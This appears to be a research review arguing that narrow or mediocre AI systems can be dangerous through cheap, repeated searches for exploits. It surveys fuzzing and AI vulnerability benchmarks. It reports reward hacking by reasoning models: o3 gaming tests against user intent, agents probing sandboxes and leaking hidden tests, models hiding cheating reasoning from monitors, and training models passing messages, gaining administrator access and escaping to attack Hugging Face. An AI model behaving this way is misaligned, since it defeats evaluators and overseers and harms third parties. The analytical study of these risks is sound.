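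Developers seldom publish their failures, which makes success rates hard to judge. OpenAI's October release is a partial exception, because we know that the company posed about 4,000 problems, though it released its prompts for only ten of the proofs. The 372 results are about 9% of the total, and the full solutions about 6%. An earlier announcement had given a rate of 45%, presumably for a different selection of problems. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each result took $100 to $1,000 of computing. If failures cost as much as successes, the true cost per result is about eleven times higher. A 9% success rate is excellent for someone who can recognise a correct answer, but a typical attempt is worthless to someone who can't.

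Even a high success rate on such problems wouldn't measure reliability in work with unclear goals. To certify the Riemann proof, Sutherland and the Lean community had to confirm that it proved the intended statement, which they could do because Mathlib already contained that statement. An agent told to reduce customer complaints has no such definition of its goal. It could improve the product or make the complaint form harder to find, and a program that counts complaints would score both as successes.

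## The argument that finding exploits does not need general intelligence

Hiding a complaint form takes no great intelligence. A program that changed a website at random, and kept whatever lowered the number of complaints, would probably come across the trick sooner or later without any idea of what a complaint is. The same kind of search can find flaws in software. This is the basis of an argument that a system can be dangerous without being general, or even good:

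1. Finding an exploit is a search through possible inputs or actions.
2. A cheap test shows whether an attempt worked.
3. Attempts cost so little that the searcher can make a great many.
4. One success is enough.
5. Some successes do serious harm.

If the premises hold, a narrow or mediocre system can make up for its lack of skill by trying many times. Intelligence still helps, because a more capable system needs fewer attempts, and a weak system may never find some flaws, however long it tries.

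### Persistence in place of skill

Even a system that succeeds on only 0.2% of independent attempts will probably succeed at least once in 1,000:

$$1 - 0.998^{1000} \approx 0.86$$

A system that succeeds 20% of the time also has an 86% chance of succeeding at least once in nine attempts. For an attacker who can wait, the weaker system is therefore cheaper if each attempt costs less than about a hundredth as much as an attempt with the stronger one.

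The calculation depends heavily on the attempts being independent. The 0.2% could be an average, with the system always succeeding against one program in 500 and never against the rest. In that case, a thousand attempts on one chosen program still have only a 0.2% chance of success, because every attempt has the same result. A thousand attempts spread over a thousand programs still succeed at least once 86% of the time. So persistence helps a spy who has to get into one particular ministry much less than it helps a criminal gang that will take a ransom from anyone.

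### The price of a poor check

As in mathematics, cheap attempts are worth little without a cheap check. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions (short sections of code that each do one job), of which 10 contain a flaw, and a model inspects them all. It flags 90% of the flawed functions but also 5% of the sound ones. That makes 9 correct reports and about 500 false ones, so the share of reports that are real is

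$$\frac{9}{9 + 0.05 \times 9{,}990} \approx 0.018$$

or about 2%. If an expert needs an hour to judge each report, the nine flaws cost more than 500 hours of work. For even half of the reports to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.09%.

Running each suspected exploit removes most of this work. If the program releases a file it should have protected, the flaw is real, and the 500 false reports can be ruled out without anyone reading them. But someone has to build that test, which may take more skill than the search. Crashes are easy to detect, for example, but many are useless to an attacker, and a flaw that shows one customer another customer's records may not cause a crash.

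### Programs that find flaws without understanding them

Software testers have used this kind of search for decades. They run fuzzers, programs that feed another program huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs and check for crashes. In 1990, Barton Miller and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin reported that random characters had crashed or frozen between a quarter and a third of the utilities on each version of Unix they tested.

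A fuzzer that tries purely random input soon gets stuck. If a program opens only files that begin with a particular four bytes, a random file gets past the check about once in 4.3 billion tries. Later fuzzers, such as Michał Zalewski's American Fuzzy Lop, record which parts of the program run and keep any input that reaches new code. If the program checks the four bytes one after another, the fuzzer can find them one at a time, in at most $4 \times 256 = 1{,}024$ tries. In 2014, Zalewski ran American Fuzzy Lop on a program that reads JPEG images, with a starting file that contained only the word "hello". Within hours it had produced a valid image. But when a program compares all four bytes in a single step, a partly correct guess reaches no new code, so the fuzzer again needs billions of tries.

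Google's OSS-Fuzz service runs fuzzers continuously on open-source software. By August 2023, it had helped developers find and fix more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in about 1,000 projects. Fuzzers can't hold a conversation or solve a word problem, so this record is very good evidence that finding flaws doesn't require general ability. It is weaker evidence that finding exploits doesn't, because turning a crash into a working attack is a further step.

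DARPA, the American defence research agency, tested that further step in its Cyber Grand Challenge in August 2016. Seven computer systems had to find flaws in unfamiliar programs, write exploits for those flaws and repair their own copies of the programs without human help. The winner, Mayhem, combined fuzzing with symbolic execution, which treats a program's input as an unknown and solves for the values that would lead to a given point in the program. Mayhem then entered a contest against human teams and finished last. DARPA had also made the task easier by using programs written for the event, which ran on a stripped-down operating system. A narrow system could therefore do the whole task in 2016, but only on simplified software and less well than human experts.

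Game-playing programs have found flaws in games that nobody had told them to look for. In 2018, Patryk Chrabaszcz, Ilya Loshchilov and Frank Hutter trained small neural networks on Atari games with an evolution strategy, which makes random variations of a network, lets each variant play, and moves the weights towards those of the highest scorers. In the arcade game Q*bert, one network finished the first level and then jumped around seemingly at random. The game didn't advance to the next level, the platforms began to blink, and the score climbed towards a million. The researchers didn't know why this worked, and knew of no one who had found the bug before. The trick was unreliable, since the same network got a low score in 22 of 30 test games.

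Joel Lehman and colleagues collected dozens of such stories from researchers who work with simulated evolution. One program had to land a simulated aircraft with as little force as possible. It applied a force so large that it overflowed the simulator's arithmetic and registered as zero, which earned a perfect score for a landing that would have destroyed the plane. In a tournament of a game like noughts and crosses on an unlimited board, one entrant won by playing moves so far away that its opponents ran out of memory trying to represent the board and crashed.

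People tell these stories because they are surprising, and nobody counted the runs in which no exploit turned up. The exploited programs were also simulators and games that no one had tried to defend. In each case, a computer could recalculate an exact score thousands of times using almost no resources, as the second and third premises require. The stories show that a search can find flaws its designers had missed, but the fuzzers' record on widely used software is much better evidence of danger.

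Training a language model by reinforcement learning is also a search, and it can find exploits in the same way. Engineers at the AI company Poolside discovered that a model in training had improved by 20% over a weekend on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software repairs. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* reports that the model's new score of about 64% would have put it first on the leaderboard, ahead of much bigger models. Its scores on other benchmarks showed no such jump, and it turned out that the model, though mediocre by the leaderboard's standards, had found and exploited a flaw in the test.

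### Reasoning models that game their own tests

Unlike the Q*bert network, reasoning models can often recognize that they are exploiting a bug. In early 2025, Alexander Bondarenko and colleagues asked language models to win against Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any of them. Some reasoning models edited the file that recorded the positions of the pieces instead of trying to outplay Stockfish.

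METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* reported similar behaviour in OpenAI's o3 that year. The model gamed 39 of 128 runs (30.4%) on the machine-learning assignments of RE-Bench, but only 8 of 1,087 runs (0.7%) on a broader set of software tasks called HCAST. One likely reason is that o3 could see the whole scoring program on RE-Bench, which made flaws in it much easier to find. On one assignment, to make a training script run faster, o3 gamed all 21 runs, for example by working out the answer in advance and storing it.

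Asking o3 not to cheat made hardly any difference. In 20 runs of each prompt, o3 planned to game the task 80% of the time with the original wording, 80% when told not to cheat, and 95% when told to use only methods the designer had probably intended. With so few runs, chance could explain the differences. After o3 made one such plan, METR asked it ten times whether the plan matched the user's intention, and it answered no every time. People paid to do the same tasks almost never cheated this way, although they had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

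In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) tested models in eight settings, five of which involved no coding. In one of them, a model playing a salesperson could meet its quota only by recording invalid sales. Every leading model they tested gamed the specification at least some of the time in most of the settings, Grok 4 most often and the Claude models least. They also compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, and the later model in each pair gamed the specification between 32% and 170% more often.

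Most of these settings are deliberately easy to game so that weak models can take part. The results therefore measure models' tendency to exploit flaws more than their ability to do so, which is useful for judging risk because most benchmarks measure only ability. The increase after training averaged 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned such tricks in coding environments during training.

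In *Coding or Cheating?* (November 2026), Gui gave models 20 hard repair tasks from large open-source projects, after removing every trace of the known solutions and cutting off network access. Nearly every model still searched for an existing solution, even though there was none to find. The models typically began with an honest attempt at the task. When that stalled, they searched the project's stored history for a later, corrected version, and in some runs they also searched the rest of the computer and tested the limits of the sandbox. The attempts to find a solution were concentrated on the hardest tasks.

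Gui interprets this as a shortcut that models learned in leaky training environments, "not a sign of intelligence". That is plausible, since a model that reasoned well about its situation might have given up sooner. But it is not very reassuring, because the argument about exploits does not assume that the search was a sign of intelligence. On an ordinary developer's machine, the same search would reach private files and passwords.

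Claude Opus 4.8 was the exception in Gui's study, showing almost none of this behaviour. Gui concludes that recent Claude models no longer have the problem, but a study from the coding company Cursor gives good reason to doubt this. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain used an AI auditor to examine 731 runs by the same model on SWE-bench Pro, at its maximum reasoning setting. In 63% of its successful runs, the model had retrieved the known fix, mostly from the public web, instead of working it out. The model had web access in Jain's tests but not in Gui's, where it also could not change files. A low rate in one environment is evidently a poor predictor of the rate in another.

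### Inflated scores that are also evidence

To see how much the retrieved answers had inflated the scores, Jain reran the benchmarks with the project history sealed and internet access restricted:

| Model and benchmark | Open | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 Max, SWE-bench Pro | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| Composer 2.5, SWE-bench Pro | 74.7% | 54.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 Max, SWE-bench Multilingual | 91.2% | 82.0% |
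| GPT-5.5 (extra high), SWE-bench Multilingual | 77.8% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 Max, SWE-bench Multilingual | 76.3% | 76.1% |

Composer 2.5, Cursor's own model, lost the most. Opus 4.8 lost only 14 points on SWE-bench Pro, although retrieved fixes accounted for about 55 of its 87 points, or 63%. It could apparently solve roughly three quarters of those problems without looking up the fixes. Retrieval did inflate the scores, but a model that cheats on a task may still be able to do it.

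Cheating can distort time horizons much more, because they depend on a few long tasks. METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same harness. The model's 50% horizon was about 11.3 hours when the cheating runs were counted as failures and over 270 hours when they were counted as successes. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR doesn't regard any of these figures as a robust measurement.

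Runs that spoil a measurement of coding ability are also direct evidence of the ability to find exploits. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed details of hidden tests, which is an exploit in the ordinary sense. An evaluator who simply discards such a run loses a result that matters for security. How much it matters depends on the difficulty of the exploit. Looking up a published fix takes hardly any skill. Getting hidden tests out of a grading system takes considerable skill, though people build graders for convenience and seldom defend them as well as a bank defends its servers.

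Researchers disagree about whether more capable models do more reward hacking. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds that the methods are becoming more sophisticated but the evidence on how often models use them is mixed. Jain found much larger gaps in newer Claude models than in older ones, but no such increase in the GPT models. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, found the reverse. They gave coding agents a specification and visible tests, then ran hidden tests that combined the same features as a real user would. Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests, and the smaller models had larger gaps between visible and hidden results.

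SpecBench is ambiguous evidence for the claim that mediocre systems can find exploits. The gap between a small model's pass rates on the visible and hidden tests could mean that it built something that only satisfied the visible ones, or that it tried to build the real thing and got the combinations wrong.

### Schneier's conditions

In April 2021, before chatbots were in wide use, the security expert Bruce Schneier described where this kind of search would work. His essay *When AIs Start Hacking*, published on Schneier on Security, applies the word "hacking" to any system of rules, including tax codes and financial regulations. In this sense, a tax loophole is a vulnerability, and a company that uses it is running an exploit. Schneier assumes no evil intent and no sudden leap in intelligence. His examples are modest, such as a robot vacuum cleaner that was supposed to learn not to bump into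 things and instead learned to drive backwards, because it had no bump sensors at the back.

Schneier also argued that before an AI can begin to look for a hack, someone has to put all the rules of the environment into a form that a computer can use, give the AI a goal, and supply feedback on how well it is doing. These conditions hold perfectly in chess but not in most of human life. He therefore thought the ambiguity of ordinary rules would be a defence in the near term, and expected trouble first in areas that are well specified and almost entirely digital, such as finance and tax.

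Language models have weakened half of this defence, because they can read a tax code in ordinary English and nobody has to translate the rules first. Schneier also assumed that an AI would cheat because it had no concept of what people wanted, whereas o3 could state that its plan went against the user's intention and still follow it. The need for feedback remains. A model may propose a thousand tax loopholes in an afternoon, but an auditor or a court decides whether each one works, possibly years later. As in the earlier calculation, the company then has a pile of reports, most of them probably false, and no easy way to sort them.

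### Transformer's wider claim

Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* extends the case to biology and persuasion. It argues that debates about general intelligence distract from nearer threats, and that people who think general AI is far off should still worry. Progress has been uneven, so the first harm to a whole society may come from systems that are "superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre everywhere else". A motivated expert could develop a biological weapon using a system with powerful biological abilities, even if it weren't general. The essay also says that other risks, such as loss of control, do depend on general AI.

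The argument for biology differs from the one about search because laboratory attempts are slow and expensive, and a failure can injure the person making the attempt. A model that is right 0.2% of the time is useless there. A narrow system could still be dangerous, but it would have to be good within its domain. Biology therefore supports the claim that narrow systems can be dangerous, but gives very little support to the same claim about mediocre ones.

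Persuasion resembles software in that its success can sometimes be measured quickly. Nobody has a quick test of whether a conversation is good for someone, but a company can easily measure whether the user liked the reply. Training that rewards approval can find flattery the same way the evolution strategy found the Q*bert bug, and Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues class sycophancy as a form of specification gaming. Transformer's example is OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was so sycophantic that the essay calls it arguably a case of emotional manipulation, which may have played a part in several suicides. The argument only covers persuasion whose success shows up at once in a click or a rating.

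### Whether specialised tools got there first

Skeptics sometimes reply that people have already found the flaws worth exploiting. Well-paid teams with purpose-built tools have searched important software for years, so a new AI would be competing with them. Most computers that are easy to infect are already in someone's network of hijacked machines, and if there were an easy way to steal a billion dollars, someone would have used it by now.

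One objection is that specialised tools have already found every flaw that an AI could find. This is a reasonable objection to stories in which one AI finds a vast supply of flaws that everyone else has missed, but it concedes the main point of the argument about exploits. The tools are narrow systems, so if they have already found all these flaws, finding them didn't require general intelligence.

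It also exaggerates how thoroughly people have searched. Those who find a serious flaw can sell it to a government or a spyware company instead of reporting it, and the flaw then stays open for the next person to discover. Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?* describes a case from 2021, in which attackers took over phones by way of an old image format buried inside a PDF reader. They used the format's own operations to build a small working computer inside the image decoder. Skilled people made that exploit, so it isn't evidence of what weak systems can do. But it shows that a serious flaw can survive for years in a product that rich companies and hostile states both have reason to inspect. Developers also write new software every day, which no earlier tool has searched. (Experiments with small and large models on real software test directly how much the older tools have left to find.)

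### When defenders run the same search

A tool that finds flaws in software is as useful to the software's owner as to an attacker. Nintil imagines systems trained specifically to predict vulnerabilities, which could check code before release or look for ways to break into a system. Schneier thinks defenders will benefit more in the long run, because they can find and fix flaws before anyone uses the product.

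An attacker needs only one flaw, so defenders have to find them all. If a program has 10 flaws and a search finds each with a probability of 90%, it finds all 10 only about 35% of the time ($0.9^{10}$). But persistence helps defenders too. A second, independent search raises the chance of having found all 10 to 90%, and a third raises it to 99%. If the tool misses the same flaw every time, an attacker with the same tool will miss it too. The advantage goes to whoever searches first and can act on the results, which for new software is normally the developer.

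Old software is harder to defend because an attacker can use a flaw on the day it is found, while the owner has to write a repair, make sure that it breaks nothing else, and install it on every affected machine, some of which no longer receive updates. Laws are even harder to fix. Schneier points out that amending a tax code can take years, and that a loophole's powerful supporters may block any change. He therefore expects a dangerous transition before defence gains the advantage in the long run. Checking whether repairs keep pace with discoveries requires records of real attacks.

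### Human systems without a cheap check

The objection that most limits the argument is that few human institutions give quick, accurate feedback. Nintil expects surprising hacks in code and games, where a computer can simulate the system efficiently or cause and effect are strictly regular. Nintil doubts that such hacks extend to society, and gives the example of an AI starting a civil war in Brazil by throwing cupcakes at a puppy. No search could find such a plan, because nobody can run a million trials on Brazil.

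Failure also has consequences outside a simulation. An attacker who has a copy of a program can attack it all year without anyone noticing. A live bank can see the attempts, block the sender, warn other banks and call the police. After the first few failures, later attempts are no longer independent or low-risk, so the 86% figure doesn't apply.

These points rule out most of the more exotic scenarios. Many attacks remain possible, however, because hospitals, power companies and banks run on software, much of which an attacker can obtain and study in private. The attacker can find an exploit by trial and error on a copy, then use it to do harm in a hospital, where trial and error would have been impossible. Attackers can also check quickly whether some attacks on people have worked. A fraudster who sends a thousand emails knows within a day who has clicked on the link, and one success may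 be enough.

### Whether failed attacks give warning

A last, more hopeful objection is that if weak systems can attempt attacks, they will do so before strong systems exist, and most of the attempts will fail in public. People will then improve their defences. Overconfidence makes early failures more likely. Suppose 100 attackers each need ten months to prepare, and their estimates of that time average ten months with a standard deviation of two. On average, the first to strike will do so after about five months and will be badly unprepared.

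METR takes a similar view of the cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol. It finds the model's obvious misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it suggests that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch more serious tendencies. METR would worry more if later models misbehaved much less, since they might only have learned to hide it. Rogero cites research that gives some support to this concern. When developers penalised models whenever a monitor found plans to cheat in their written reasoning, the models learned to disguise the reasoning and continued to cheat.

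A warning is useful only if someone notices it and does enough about it. In 2026, as Rogero recounts, strong OpenAI models in training exploited an internal software management system for more than two months, first to pass messages to one another and later with administrator powers. The company found out in early July, when the system crashed, which was about as clear a warning as a developer could get. It withdrew the models' access, repaired the flaws and continued the training. Within days, the models found another way to communicate through the same system. Soon afterwards they broke out onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on the tests they had been set.

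A failed bid for world domination would leave time to prepare for the next one. Weak systems may give less warning, because someone can run a fuzzer or a small model on a private copy of a program and fail thousands of times without outsiders noticing. Outsiders may learn of the attempts only when one succeeds, after the exploit has already done harm such as shutting down a hospital.

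## Experiments on finding and exploiting software flaws

To break into a program, an attacker has to choose where in the code to look, spot a flaw, make sure it isn't a false alarm, and build a working exploit. A system can be good at one stage and useless at the next. In 2026, people who disagreed about how dangerous AI hacking had become were often comparing experiments that tested different stages.

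### Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to selected companies and open-source developers, so that they could secure important software before similar models became widely available. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's tests, which covered all four stages.

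Each test began with a program and its source code in a container without internet access. The model ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, with a prompt that was essentially a request to find a vulnerability. It first rated the files from 1 to 5 by how likely they were to contain an interesting flaw. Separate copies of the model then took one file each, starting with the highest-rated, read the code and ran the program to check whether suspected flaws were real. A final copy reviewed the reports and dropped flaws that were real but unimportant.

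Most of the flaws in the report make a program read or write the wrong part of its memory. A tool called AddressSanitizer detects these errors as they happen, so ruling out false alarms took little judgement. A search needs an easy, exact check like this, but many other kinds of flaw have no comparable tool.

The best-known discovery was a 27-year-old flaw that let an outsider crash machines running OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. OpenBSD tracks network data with numbers that return to zero after reaching a maximum. Spotting the flaw requires noticing that the code fails to check one end of a range, and that its comparisons contradict each other when two numbers are very far apart. About a thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found this flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which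 run it would be.

The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video library FFmpeg that every fuzzer had missed. The flaw appears only when a single frame contains tens of thousands of pieces. Ordinary frames have a handful, so random changes to ordinary files almost never trigger it. Carlini and colleagues don't consider the flaw critical, but it is good evidence that an AI can find flaws that older tools miss.

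Anthropic's models improved most at building exploits. The earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, turned flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. In another test, each model made one attempt at each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source projects, and the researchers graded the worst crash on a five-level scale. Opus 4.6's highest result was level 3, which it reached once. Mythos Preview reached level 5, complete control of the program, on ten fully patched targets.

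According to Carlini and colleagues, Anthropic didn't explicitly train the model for these abilities, which came with general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. If so, building exploits depends more on broad ability than is assumed in the argument about cheap search. Outsiders can't check the claim about training, because Anthropic doesn't publish its training data.

In April, outsiders couldn't check most of the model's discoveries because more than 99% of the flaws were still unrepaired and Anthropic was therefore keeping the details secret. Human experts had reviewed 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* objected that this figure leaves out how many false alarms the model produced before anyone filtered its output. The evidence has improved since. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) report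 in *SoK*, a review of AI in vulnerability research, that independent firms had confirmed 90.6% of the 1,752 findings they assessed.

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AISI, found a significant improvement in simulated attacks that take many steps. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports that a later version of the model completed one such simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and another, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10.

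### Small models and a single function

The security company AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding and repairing flaws, responded on the day of the announcement. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort tested whether small, cheap models could spot two of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. Fort isolated the code that contained each flaw, so the models didn't have to choose where to look, and asked eight models in a single call without tools whether the code had security vulnerabilities.

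One flaw, in the server operating system FreeBSD, let an outsider take complete control of the machine. The code copied incoming data into a space that could be too small, a classic mistake in C. All eight models found it, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens. Only GPT-OSS-120b, a model with downloadable weights, recovered the full explanation of the OpenBSD flaw. Kimi K2 recovered part of it. Qwen3 32B, which had rated the severity of the FreeBSD flaw correctly, classified the OpenBSD code as secure.

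In a third test, Fort gave models a harmless piece of Java code. The code looks vulnerable because it seems to pass a user's input to a database, but it discards that input. The small model GPT-OSS-20b detected this, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and most versions of GPT-5.4 didn't. Fort concluded that no model is best at every security task, and that the competitive advantage comes from the system rather than the model.

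A reader then gave GPT-OSS-20b the repaired version of the FreeBSD code, and the model still reported a vulnerability. Fort responded by running six models three times each on both versions:

| Model | Reported the flaw in the original code | Recognised the repaired code as safe |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
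| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The six models reported a flaw in all 18 runs on the original code and in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code. A program that called all code vulnerable would also have scored eight out of eight in the first test, but unlike such a program, the models identified the faulty copying and worked out roughly how much space it had. Repaired code is a harder test than ordinary sound code because it closely resembles the flawed version. But sound functions far outnumber flawed ones in a real program, so even a much lower false-alarm rate would produce many more false reports than correct ones.

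Fort also asked the models how an attacker could exploit the FreeBSD flaw, after telling them which defences were missing. Their plans were sensible, but nobody ran any of them. None of the plans included the method Mythos Preview had used to get round a limit on the size of the attack. Fort accepts that the experiment doesn't show that small models could find and exploit the flaw on their own.

The prompt for the OpenBSD flaw gave the models a strong hint by telling them to consider how the comparisons behave when the numbers wrap round. AISLE also has a commercial interest in concluding that the system around a model matters more than the model, just as Anthropic has an interest in the opposite conclusion.

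### The same flaws without hints

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) repeated the test without such hints. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, ran five models (Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.6-plus) eight times on each flaw. When they received the whole file, as models did in Anthropic's tests, none of them fully identified either flaw. Qwen came closest on OpenBSD, where it mentioned the right function in all eight runs but made it the main finding only once.

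The models did better when Semgrep gave them only the flawed function. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 found the FreeBSD flaw and part of its mechanism every time, and Qwen did so in six of eight runs. On OpenBSD, most models found the missing check but not the wraparound, which appeared in only 4 of the 40 answers. DeepSeek gave one of those four answers but still concluded that the code was safe. AISLE's hint had therefore supplied the part that models usually missed, and even with it, only one of the eight models AISLE tested fully explained the flaw.

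Eight failures are weak evidence that a model can't find a flaw, especially since Anthropic had used a thousand runs on OpenBSD. Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models* reports that Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both reproduced the FreeBSD flaw and that Opus 4.6 also reproduced the OpenBSD one, at a cost of less than $30 per file scanned. Neither model fully reproduced the FFmpeg flaw. Vidoc is another vendor, but its result suggests that the leading public models of the time could spot some of these flaws in a suitable harness, though it doesn't show what weaker models can do.

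### Ninety-five flaws and ten cheaper models

Two flaws are too few to settle that question. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, July 2026) tested ten models on 95 flaws in eight widely used open-source projects. Five had downloadable weights, and the other five were the small or "flash" models of large companies. None was a frontier model, and they cost between $0.03 and $1.50 per million input tokens.

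For each flaw, the model received one to seven files, usually about 900 lines in total, including the file that contained the flaw. It received neither the repair nor a description of the flaw. It reported what it found, and further model calls reviewed each report and rejected the weak ones. Every model made four passes over all 95 flaws with a security briefing on the code, which a model had written beforehand, and four without. A stronger model, which wasn't told which model had written each report, gave credit only if the report named the right place, cause, conditions and effect.

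The best model, GPT-5.6 Luna, found 65 of the 95 flaws (68%) in four passes. The worst, Mistral Small 4, found 38. Six of the ten found at least 50. The kind of code made a large difference:

| Language | Flaws | Found by the median model | Missed by all ten models |
|---|---|---|---|
| JavaScript | 24 | 81% | 0 |
| PHP | 26 | 63% | 2 |
| C | 45 | 31% | 9 |

These figures are for four passes with the briefing. Every model found 21 of the flaws, and no model found 11 others. JavaScript and PHP are mostly used for websites. The C projects include OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic. Simecek and colleagues suspect that C is harder because the evidence for a flaw is often spread across many functions, some outside the files the model reads.

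The results also show how badly the assumption of independent attempts can fail. With the briefing, a single pass found roughly 37% of the flaws on average. If every pass had that chance with every flaw, independently of the others, four passes would find

$$1 - 0.63^4 \approx 0.84$$

or about 80 of the 95. The models actually averaged 51. Forty passes, four by each of the ten models, would miss a given flaw about once in 100 million times ($0.63^{40}$). In reality, 11 flaws survived all forty.

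Much of the shortfall arises because some flaws are harder to find than others. But repeated passes still agreed with one another more than independent attempts would, even after Simecek and colleagues used a statistical model to account for the difficulty of each flaw and the strength of each AI model. A model that misses a flaw once is likely to miss it again for the same reason. Mixing models helps a little. One pass by each of the four best models found 68 flaws on average, compared with 65 for four passes by the best one. Twelve passes divided among three cheap models found 70 for $66, about half the cost of the four passes by GPT-5.6 Luna.

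Cheap, repeated scans are therefore much more useful to an attacker who would accept any of a thousand websites as a target than to one who needs a flaw in a particular well-audited C library. In such a library, the fortieth scan may find nothing that the first missed.

The test also favours the models in several ways. It gave them the right files, so it didn't measure whether they could choose where to look. All 95 flaws were AISLE's own published discoveries, made with its AI system, so the collection lacks flaws that no such system can find. Some of the published descriptions may have been in the models' training data. Simecek and colleagues, who are all affiliated with AISLE, acknowledge these limits and have released their data. They also note that the test can't give a false-alarm rate, because nobody checked whether the other reports were real. With the briefing, a model produced about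 four distinct reports for each of the 95 flaws it found, which a human reviewer could manage.

### How much a harness helps a weak model

In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (October 2026), Galea Curmi and Wilde tested four models on a working program whose flaws weren't public, so no model could have memorised them. They compared a minimal prompt with a harness that combined detailed security instructions with a map of how the program's functions call one another. With the harness, the severity-weighted total of confirmed flaws was 86% higher for Gemma-4-31B, the weakest model, 36% higher for GLM-5.1, 20% higher for Composer-2.5 and 2% higher for GPT-5.5, the strongest.

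This looks like a simple rule that weaker models benefit more, but the separate results are less tidy. The table gives the average number of confirmed security flaws per run, without weighting:

| Model | Minimal prompt | Detailed instructions | Instructions and map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 13.0 | 21.0 | 25.5 |
| GLM-5.1 | 30.5 | 71.5 | 42.0 |
| Composer-2.5 | 72.5 | 91.5 | 87.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.0 | 86.5 | 80.0 |

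The instructions helped every model and more than doubled GLM-5.1's total. Adding the map helped only Gemma and erased most of GLM-5.1's gain from the instructions. Each figure is an average of two runs, and a model's total could change by a third from one run to the next. The study is good evidence that a harness can help weak models a great deal, but not that the gain falls steadily as models get stronger. Even at its best, Gemma found less than a third as many flaws as GPT-5.5.

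Size and price were poor predictors of which models were weak. In a wider comparison of 24 set-ups, Qwen 3.8, with 27 billion parameters, found 96 confirmed security flaws per run, more than GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 5. The slightly larger Gemma found 21. GLM-5.3-Flash found 93.5, at about five cents per flaw. A small model can therefore match a frontier model at finding flaws, at least in this kind of web software, but one can't assume that any particular small model will.

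The models also had to review their own reports in a separate session to reject false alarms. In the comparison of 24 set-ups, between 5.5% and 34.5% of the security reports that passed this review were wrong or unconfirmed. The models kept 3,979 confirmed flaws but discarded another 455 real ones that they hadn't reported elsewhere in the same run, about 10% of the total. Self-review is a useful filter, but it is much less reliable than a tool that detects a crash.

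### Choosing where to look

The tests by AISLE and Semgrep supplied the right file or function, but a large project may have thousands of files. In *Look Here, Then Decide*, De Wachter, Volkov and colleagues (2026) examined how far a very small model can help choose where to look. Their model, which has about 4 billion weights, reads a function and, instead of writing text, scores each possible answer to a fixed question, such as whether the code handles data from an untrusted source.

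By itself, the model was a weak detector. It scored a flawed function above an unrelated sound function 73% of the time, and above the repaired version of the same function 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The researchers therefore used it only to decide which candidates to examine first. Ordinary programs found these candidates by searching each project for suspicious patterns, such as a safety check that a past repair had added in one place but not in a similar place nearby.

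A fair test of the model's ranking used 75 publicly known flaws in projects where the researchers had found nothing themselves. The model put 16 of them among the top 25 candidates for their project, a modest gain over the 11 or so expected from a random order. Most of the other known flaws were in functions the model never saw, because the pattern searches had not selected them.

Even so, the method found 187 confirmed memory flaws in a search of more than 4,000 projects on three desktop machines. Stronger coding agents and people checked the flaws, and each one counted only if it produced a crash. De Wachter and colleagues recount that an OpenAI run with a frontier model specialised in security cost about $1.2 million and confirmed 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, or roughly $1,280 per flaw. The kernel is a much harder target, so the two projects aren't directly comparable, but they show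 that a broad search can be cheap.

### Building a working exploit

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), the largest test of exploit-building, gives AI agents flaws that somebody else has already found. Its 898 flaws come from ordinary applications, the Linux kernel and V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. An agent receives a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It has two hours to turn the flaw into an attack that runs code with privileges it shouldn't have, and must retrieve a secret string as proof. Another AI agent checks that the attack used the intended flaw.

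Wang and colleagues first ran every task with standard defences switched off, then repeated each model's successful tasks with the defences on:

| Model | Exploits without defences | Exploits with defences |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 |
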